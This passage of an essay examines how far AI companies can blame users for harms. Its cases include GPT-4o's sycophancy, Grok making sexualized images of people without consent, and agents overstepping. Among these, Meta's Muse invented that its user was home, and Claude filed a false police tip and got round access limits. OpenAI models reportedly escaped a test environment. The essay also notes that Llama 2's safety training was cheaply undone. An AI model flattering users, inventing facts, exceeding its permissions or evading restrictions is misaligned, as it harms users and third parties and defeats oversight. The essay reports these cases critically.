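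### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

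Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's café. One answer points out the risks and another praises the plan. The main signal scores the answers for accuracy and safety, and the other signal scores them for user approval.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
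| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer at 20% and the praise at 40%, although nobody at the company asked for flattery. OpenAI believes something like this happened because several changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But other tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no launch test specifically for flattery. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

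OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its models were still handling badly. These are changes to the product, not advice to users, but outsiders can't tell how often a bad result has stopped a launch.

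In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm versions lost more than half of their advantage in engagement within a month. A short trial could therefore lead a developer to choose a warmer model than people later wanted.

Cigarette companies publicly denied that nicotine was addictive, whereas OpenAI explained its mistake a week after the release. It did not blame users for their ratings, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

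A company faces a harder choice when customers know what a model is like and still want it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Respect for adults' choices is a good reason to restore a model. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, so a company that cites such demand may have helped create it.

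### Where the profit lies

Alcohol and gambling companies earn a disproportionate share of their revenue from heavy consumers. No comparable estimate seems to exist for chatbots, so the best available guide is how AI companies charge.

Under a flat subscription, heavy use costs the company money. Suppose a subscription is $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 10 cents in computing. A customer who talks for 20 hours a month leaves the company $18, and one who talks for 150 hours leaves it $5. A brewery's heaviest drinkers, by contrast, are among its most profitable customers. But attachment can still be profitable for an AI company if it keeps people from cancelling. If the light user leaves after three months and the heavy user stays for two years, the company makes $54 from the first and $120 from the second.

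Developers also sell access to their models by the amount of text processed, mainly to businesses that build the model into their own software. Revenue then rises with use, but an insurer that processes a million claims is not a vulnerable customer. If the customer runs a companion app, however, the developer earns more when lonely people talk for longer. The company running the app has to pay for those conversations, so whether it gains from longer ones depends on how it charges its users.

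Advertising gives companies the clearest reason to want long conversations, since people who stay longer can see more advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said it would not show them to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as mental health. That policy stops the company from earning money directly from a conversation about suicide, but the company can still earn more from an adult who talks about other things for five hours a day. Montag and Becker doubt that AI companies will make safer products soon if they copy social media's business model.

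AI companies that charge a flat subscription therefore have less financial motive to encourage dependence than alcohol or gambling companies do, but the motive grows as a company relies more on advertising. A team that has to increase the time people spend talking to a chatbot also has a reason to make it clingy, however the company charges.

### Children and teenagers

Whatever the product, a company has a poor defence if it says that a child chose to use it. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Banning chatbots for minors would take more away from them than banning cigarettes does, because many also use chatbots for schoolwork. Companies that admit teenagers therefore have to make the product safe enough for them.

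Two reports from October 2026 suggest that OpenAI has not yet managed this. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media for families, tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports a finding that the alerts to parents did not work as they should. Testers look for failures, so their results do not measure how often the product fails in ordinary use. But parents who expect an alert may watch their children less closely, so unreliable alerts could be worse than no alerts.

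Parents often do not know what their children discuss with chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 63% of surveyed young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The girl also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the messages alone cannot establish what caused her illness.

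### What ordinary users gain

Chatbots are useful to many people who never come to harm. In a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks from their own fields. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better. Current models are far more capable. But a user who benefits can also be harmed. Dagnino and colleagues found converging evidence that people who rely heavily on AI lose skills and perform worse when it is unavailable.

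People also value chatbots as a source of support. In the American survey, 19% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 25% found the advice very helpful and 67% somewhat helpful. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects surveys of the general adult population in which 24% to 47% had used chatbots this way. The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good, because people also rate flattery highly. But many of these users may have had no therapist to ask, and a company that refused all such conversations would leave them with less help.

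These benefits seriously weaken the comparison with tobacco. Cigarettes are deadly and give smokers little benefit, so a rule that reduces smoking does good even if it affects every smoker. A rule that reduced all chatbot use would take something valuable from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom seem to be in no danger.

The comparison with alcohol is much stronger, because it doesn't assume the product is useless. Most drinkers enjoy alcohol without serious trouble, but governments still restrict how companies sell it to protect the rest. That most people enjoy drinking is a reason to choose rules that leave moderate drinkers alone, and the same reasoning applies to moderate users of chatbots.

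AI companies could also tone down the behaviour that builds attachment and keep most of what makes a chatbot useful, since Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warm chatbots as no more helpful than the cold ones. A brewer can't remove the danger and sell the same drink, because alcohol is both what drinkers enjoy and what harms them. Some people would miss a chatbot's warmth, but the benefits of chatbots for work, study and advice don't justify leaving a flattering model as it is.

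## Users who intend harm, and what developers can still do after release

Some people use AI to hurt somebody else on purpose. Smokers and gamblers mostly harm themselves and their families, and a drunk driver seldom wants to hit anyone. A company has its best case for blaming the user when someone chooses to humiliate or threaten another person with a chatbot. But the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers, can still watch how people use the model, change it overnight or withdraw it. Cigarette makers and brewers lose that control once they sell the product.

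Online gambling companies come closest to this power. They hold a record of every bet, and British licence conditions require them to look for signs of harm in customers' accounts and act on them. A brewery could not do this because it doesn't know who drinks its beer. Gambling records consist mainly of stakes and times, whereas a chatbot's logs may contain a person's fears, fantasies and quarrels. An AI company therefore has more information to act on, but reading it is a greater invasion of privacy.

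### What Grok allowed

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on X, Musk's social network. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (KQED, 2026) reports that from December 2024 paying subscribers could ask Grok to edit an image in a post, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. In December 2025 X opened image generation to all its users. Late that month Grok began carrying out large numbers of requests to alter other people's photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that the request "put her in a transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January.

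Grok could alter a photograph of someone without that person's consent. One woman, who later sued, posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January. She says she found the next day that Grok had turned it into a sexualized image and published the result.

Musk had promoted Grok as an edgier chatbot than its rivals, and its image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, he joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. These pictures did much less harm than fake pictures of schoolgirls do, but reposting them showed users that Grok's owner found the feature funny.

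### How many images

AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined a collection of images generated by Grok in early January. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, later estimated totals.

| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Of about 20,000 images, more than half showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
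| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or 41% of posts |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | About 3 million sexualized images, or 65% of the total, including about 23,000 of children |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, classified 12,995 of them as sexualized with the help of AI, and used that share to estimate the total. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. Classification errors could widen that range.

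CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the adults may have asked for pictures of themselves. But even if women had consented to nine in ten of the images of them in the lower estimate, Grok would still have made 180,000 sexualized images of women without their consent.

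### "The same consequences"

X's safety account responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the company neither apologized for what Grok could do nor announced any change to it. Musk had already made the same threat in reply to a supporter who said that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes with it.

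A pen is a poor comparison for Grok because the person holding a pen has to do the drawing, and few people can draw a convincing nude of a stranger. Grok did the skilled work in response to a one-line request, and its own account then published the picture. An illustrator who drew such pictures to order and displayed them in the street would still be responsible for them, even though customers had asked for them.

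X was right that people who make sexual images of children deserve punishment. But its warning covered only illegal content, and in many places it was probably legal to make a picture of an adult stranger in a bikini. So the warning would not have protected many of the women even if X had fully enforced it.

It is also unclear whether X carried out the threat. In Jamaica Gleaner's *Grok produces sexualised photos of women and minors for users on X* (2026), law professor Wayne Unger said nobody could tell what action, if any, the company had taken against users. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said her complaints to X about fake images of herself "went nowhere". The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime for individuals to publish such images, but did not require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request until 19 May 2026.

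Punishing users one at a time would also have been slow and expensive. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate of 190 sexualized images a minute, or about 274,000 a day. If a moderator needed one minute to judge each image, X would have needed 570 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day, and they would have seen each image only after Grok made it.

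### The restrictions of 14 January

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 8 January and restricted it further six days later. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where they were illegal.

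Eleven days after telling users that they would face the consequences, the company made this change, which the women in the photographs could not have made themselves.

The restrictions left gaps. Engadget reports that the separate Grok app could still digitally undress people. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A company can often say it couldn't have known what a user intended, but not when the user stated it in the request.

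### What regulators and courts have decided

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations that month, and neither had reached a decision by early December.

In the British case, the regulator, Ofcom, can investigate X, which deployed the model, but not xAI, which built it. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI lay outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about images that standalone chatbots create. Ofcom can still ask whether X dealt with the risk of such images spreading. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case to illegal content in October. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's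 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In 2026, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

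An EU ban on AI tools that undress people began to apply in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban, since the Commission had not yet enforced existing rules. That is a reasonable question about large platforms such as X, but the ban may matter more for small undressing apps, which do not have to file the risk reports that X does.

Minnesota was the first American state to ban companies from enabling users to make nude images of real people. From 1 August 2026 it could fine a company $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026)). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law while the case continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the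 harm "undisputed" but the constitutional questions "complex", so xAI may yet win. The company had told the court that it would switch off features for users in Minnesota, which a distiller cannot do with whisky it has already sold there.

People in the images have sued as well. A proposed class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). xAI tried to use X's terms of service to move the case to Texas. According to KQED, xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that one of them had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes.

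The judge refused to move or pause the case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. xAI did better in a case that a woman had brought in New York, where a judge declined in July to halt its transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Neither ruling decides whether Grok was defective.

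### The deflection test applied to Grok

The people who typed the requests could have prevented the harm simply by not typing them, while the people in the photographs could have done almost nothing short of keeping every picture of themselves off the internet. Warnings to users have another weakness here that warnings on beer advertisements don't, because the person who reads the warning is not the one who gets hurt.

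xAI could have prevented most of the harm far more cheaply than moderators or the police. It would have lost some legitimate uses, since an adult may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. But a tool could ask for proof that the photograph is her own, and the company gave up the feature within days when governments objected.

For most of those eleven days, the message to users was a substitute for changing the product. It is less clear whether X used the message to resist liability. Its statement did not ask anyone to drop a case, and in court xAI has so far relied on free speech and on its contract. On the first three questions, though, this is one of the clearest examples of deflection by an AI company.

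### A guilty user and a negligent maker

One plaintiff in the California case is not alleged to have used X. In February 2026 she learned that the police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to turn pictures of her as a child into sexual images, which he did not share on X. If that is true, he did a terrible wrong, and no failure by xAI lessens his guilt. But his guilt does not refute her complaint that xAI sold a tool that would make such images on request.

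xAI asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, and those of the other plaintiffs, during related criminal proceedings. Courts sometimes have good reasons for such a pause, such as protecting a defendant's right to stay silent. Here it would also have meant that the prosecution of one user delayed four people's claims against the maker.

The law has long held two parties responsible for the same deliberate injury. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar, and the burglar still goes to prison. Some American courts also make the careless party pay the criminal's share of the damages if the crime was the specific danger it should have guarded against. Suppose a jury awards a woman $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the man who made a fake image of her and 30% to the AI company. If each pays only its own share and the man has no money, she receives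 $30,000. Under the stricter rule, the company owes her the full $100,000 and can try to recover $70,000 from him.

The stricter rule suits cases like Grok's, where undressing strangers in images was an obvious use of the feature. It would be harsh on the maker of a word processor that somebody used to write a threat, because the maker could not have expected or stopped that threat.

### Why control increases responsibility

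AI companies often point out that they can't predict what a chatbot will write. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) examines this defence and compares chatbots with novels and video games. The title alludes to Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man's suicide, which people linked to real suicides. Goethe chose every word, but after publication he could not alter the copies or see how anyone was reading them. Game studios set the rules of play, watch for patterns among players and issue updates. Riot Games, for example, used data from League of Legends to detect abusive players and intervene.

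Voinea and colleagues conclude that an AI company is more responsible than Goethe or Riot, even though it has less control over the content because each user steers the conversation. They hold people morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented. A company that can monitor conversations as they happen can foresee more than a novelist, and it can also change the chatbot for everyone. When Replika's companion chatbots sexually harassed users, the company limited their erotic role play. If a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, Voinea and colleagues think the company may have to withdraw it.

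One objection is that being able to prevent harm does not always create a duty to do so. A telephone company could listen to calls for evidence of crime, and hardly anyone thinks it should. Another is that the argument seems to favor companies that don't monitor how people use their products, since they can't foresee harms they avoid looking for. Voinea and colleagues answer the second objection by holding companies responsible for risks they could anticipate from the design alone. Without reading anyone's messages, xAI could have expected that people would try an image editor with a "spicy mode" on photographs of strangers.

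The telephone objection is a strong argument against monitoring customers but a very weak one against changing the product. A model that refuses to undress people in images protects them without any employee reading a request. Monitoring the images that Grok's account published on X would have raised even less of a privacy problem for users, because anyone could see them.

Voinea and colleagues argue that companies make companion chatbots seem like real people, which makes it harder for users to tell what is fiction. This part of their case applies only to users who mean no harm. It is a reason to blame a lonely teenager less, but it doesn't reduce the blame on a man who knowingly misuses a stranger's photograph.

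### When a company knows about a dangerous user

Changing the model is not enough when each of a user's requests looks harmless on its own and the danger lies in who the user is. According to Bloomberg Law, the woman in the San Francisco stalking case alleges that ChatGPT wrote false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, and that her former boyfriend sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. In April 2026, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked.

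According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account in August 2025 under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day an employee reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and decided the suspension was a mistake. She says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and the company did nothing. The man was arrested in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats, but a court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was later released from a mental health facility.

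OpenAI's statement that it first learned of the situation in April is hard to reconcile with her version, and neither has been tested at trial yet. If her version is right, the company had a warning from its own system and a complaint from an identifiable victim, which is much more than a general awareness that some users are dangerous.

The company loses almost nothing by blocking an account in those circumstances, and it can restore the account if it was wrong. It should at least have to answer such a complaint promptly. Telling the police is a much more serious step, because they may then go to an innocent person's home.

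OpenAI faced that decision over an account it banned in June 2025. Its systems had flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then contacted the police. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and said it would have reported the first account under its revised rules. Sam Altman apologized to the town in April.

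The ban enforced OpenAI's policy but did not protect anyone, because a banned user can open another account or use a different chatbot, and OpenAI may no longer see what they write. OpenAI treated the conversations as serious enough to ban the user, but it told no one who might have been able to help.

A report might not have prevented the shooting either. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI eight months before the attack could have led them to look again, but nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act.

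American law offers a partial model. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. The argument for extending this duty to AI companies is that they too may learn of a threat in confidence, before anyone else does. But a therapist has training and knows the patient, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI sees a transcript from a stranger who may be writing fiction. The comparison fits the stalking case well, because the woman was identifiable and had asked for help. It fits Tumbler Ridge less well if the conversations named no target. Whether there was an identifiable target should also matter in the suit over the Florida State University shooting.

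### The privacy objection

In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Dangerous users are extremely rare, which counts against setting a much lower threshold, even after Tumbler Ridge.

Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack. An automated system flags 900 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, which is about 90,000 people. Reviewers read all the flagged conversations. They clear 99% of the innocent users and recognize 80% of the dangerous ones.

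| Stage | Dangerous users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | 1,000 | About 900 million |
| Flagged by the system | 900 | 90,000 |
| Reported to the police | 720 | 900 |

Each week employees would read the private conversations of about 90,000 innocent people, and more than half of those reported would have done nothing wrong. These assumptions are generous, because no system is known to detect planned violence this well. A visit from armed police can harm a mentally ill person. People with unwanted violent thoughts may also stop asking for help if they believe the chatbot will report them.

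These drawbacks are a strong reason not to make companies search every conversation for possible criminals, but they do not excuse a company for ignoring what it has already found. A human reviewer at OpenAI had already seen both accounts, so acting on them would have required no extra surveillance. Acting on a victim's complaint requires even less surveillance, since she supplies the information herself. A duty limited to such cases would miss some attackers, but it would leave nearly all users' conversations alone.

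Governments could also abuse a duty to report. A rule that requires companies to report people who discuss violence may, in another country, cover people who discuss a protest. This is a reason to define the duty narrowly in law, requiring a threat of serious injury before a referral and a record of each one, instead of letting each company set the threshold.

### Open-weight models

None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see the requests, block an account or repair the copies people already have. Safeguards built into the model remain in each copy, but users can remove them. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200.

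In this respect an open-weight model is more like Goethe's novel than like ChatGPT. By Voinea and colleagues' reasoning, a developer is not responsible for failing to use a power it does not have. But the developer gave up that power by choosing to release the model, and it could foresee that some users would remove the safeguards. Its duty therefore lies almost entirely in the decision to release and the work before it.

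Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because people can keep using a flawed version after the developer finds the flaw. Suppose a flaw lets people do $1 million of harm a month, and the developer finds it three months after release. If the model is hosted, the developer fixes it and the harm totals $3 million. If the model is open-weight and people keep using the flawed version for three years, the harm totals $36 million. A $5 million test that would have found the flaw before release costs more than it saves for the hosted model, but is worth paying for if the model is open-weight.

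Such a test has to include versions with the safeguards removed, because some people will use those. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what users might misuse. In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator. Some users complained. The filter could not fully prevent abuse, because people can retrain such a model on their own images, but doing so takes more skill and effort than typing a one-line request to Grok.

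Releasing a model's weights also has benefits. People who run a model on their own computers can discuss an illness or a violent dream without any company reading it, which fully resolves the privacy objection. Researchers can study the model, and small firms can adapt it cheaply. If an open-weight model adds little to what people can already do with older ones, its release does little extra harm. A developer that finds a serious danger can offer the model as a hosted service first and release the weights later, or not at all.

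After a developer publishes a model, another company may still control how people use it. Suppose a company builds an undressing app on an open-weight image generator and runs it on its own servers. It can see every photograph its customers upload and can refuse them all. It has the same control over its app that xAI had over Grok, and it should have the same duties, regardless of who trained the model.

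## AI agents: harm from acts the user did not choose

The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent selects the steps, such as browsing, sending email or buying. The user may never see the action that does the harm. By contrast, a smoker lights each cigarette, and a man who asks Grok to undress a stranger in a photo types the request himself. A company that tells an agent's user "it was your choice" can only be referring to the goal the user set and the access they gave the agent.

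Users bear some responsibility for choosing what an agent is allowed to do. Someone who lets an agent use a credit card takes a risk that someone who only asks it for advice does not. How much responsibility the user should bear for the result depends on whether they could have predicted what the agent would do.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used Muse, Meta's personal agent, to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had switched on a standing setting that let Muse message buyers, but expected it to ask him again before anyone visited. Muse accepted a reduced offer, sent the buyer the address he had entered as the pickup location, and arranged a pickup.

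The buyer drove over with his wife and daughter and sent a message from outside. Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

| Step | What Robb could have done | What Meta could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Robb lets Muse answer buyers | Refused the standing permission | Explained that answering could include agreeing a sale |
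| Muse accepts a lower price | Set a minimum price, if he had thought of it | Required approval before Muse accepted an offer |
| Muse sends the address | Kept the address out of the listing | Required approval before Muse gave out a home address |
| Muse claims that Robb is at home | Very little, unless he happened to check his messages | Trained Muse not to invent facts about its user |

The buyer could have done almost nothing to prevent the harm, because the messages came from Robb's account in the first person, with no sign that software had written them. Meta could have labelled the messages as AI-generated.

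Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb bears some responsibility, because he gave a days-old product his address and a standing permission. But allowing Muse to answer questions about a keyboard does not obviously allow it to invite a stranger to the door. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address and tested it with friends, and Muse sent the address again. If so, even a clear instruction did not protect him. The harm this time was a wasted trip, but the same message could have brought a thief.

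### What the terms make users answer for

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, do and share on their behalf. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks contract changes, dates this clause to 30 September 2026. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions and messages. They are also responsible for purchases, and must monitor their accounts and take any errors to their bank or payment provider. The section on Dots lists no duties for OpenAI.

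OpenAI asks only for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This is sensible, because an agent that needed watching at every step would be of little use. But customers may not learn how much oversight was appropriate until something has gone wrong.

American users of Muse can let it buy things through Link, Stripe's payment service. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) are much more explicit than OpenAI's. A customer who connects an agent to Link authorizes its purchases, "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". This includes purchases that contradict the customer's instructions or result from bugs or "hallucinations". The only exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side.

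Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a phone case for no more than $40, and it buys a $400 phone. Under Stripe's terms she authorized the purchase, so she cannot use Stripe's protection for American customers against unauthorized transactions. She can ask the shop to take the phone back or ask Stripe for a refund, which Stripe decides case by case. Meta describes Muse as the first agent that Link's purchase protections cover, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, so she may well get her money back. American law also limits what consumers can lose through unauthorized electronic payments, and consumers cannot waive those rights by contract, so a court might reject Stripe's definition of authorization.

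Stripe has a fair argument for refusing to insure the agent's mistakes, because it processes the payment and does not control how the agent works. The company that built the agent cannot make that argument, and if its terms also hold the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes, no company has to pay for them.

Meta has accepted more responsibility in Britain, where it launched Muse in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised its terms before the launch, in talks with the competition regulator. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the British and American terms and found that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain. British users are no better than American users at predicting what Muse will do, so the difference must come from the law and the regulators.

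Other British regulators have put duties on the companies. The head of the ICO, the data protection regulator, wrote in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta must ensure the product complies with data protection law, and that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. The financial regulator warned that a company whose agent does regulated work cannot escape financial rules by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

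### Confirmation prompts

An agent can ask its user to approve an action before taking it. Muse runs alongside a separate program called Sentinel. PPC Land reports that, according to Meta, Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and asks the user for permission when it determines that this is necessary. Purchases and emails can require explicit approval.

A prompt is much more useful than a clause in a contract, because the woman buying a phone case would see "$400" before she spent it. But it only helps if she reads it, and research on older software suggests that many people don't. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's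 warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users, but their warnings also differed in design, so how often people click through may depend partly on how the company designs the warning.

There is less evidence about AI agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. They may have approved by habit, but most of the requests may also have been harmless. A better test would include some requests that contradict the user's instructions and count how many people approve them.

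The company also decides how often the agent asks for approval. If an agent takes 300 actions a month and a user needs ten seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 50 minutes, and most people would soon stop reading the requests. If the agent asked only about the 30 actions that spend money, reveal private information or cannot be undone, checking would take five minutes. An approval given after hundreds of pointless requests is poor evidence that the user chose the action, although a company could still cite it in court. A spending limit works better for purchases because, like a maximum stake on a gambling machine, it doesn't depend on the user's attention at the time.

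### The false police tip

Some agents have caused harm when no customer was using them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites during the company's own tests and internal use.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive,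 but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around obstacles that stopped it completing a task. The police tip seems more likely to have resulted from a gap in the instructions.

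Anthropic accepted that Claude should not have submitted the form. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. No outside user could have made these changes. Anthropic had no customer to blame, so its openness here does not show how it would respond if a customer's agent had sent the tip.

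The case is a strong reason to doubt that clear instructions are enough. Anthropic's staff wrote a list of prohibitions for their own company's model, and the list still missed something important. OpenAI expects its customers to set suitable limits, although they know far less than a developer's staff about how the agent behaves, and random web pages are harder to plan for than a restaurant booking.

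OpenAI has had a more serious incident, which also involved acts no customer had chosen. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one type of training and published a report on the incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

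### California's ban on blaming the AI

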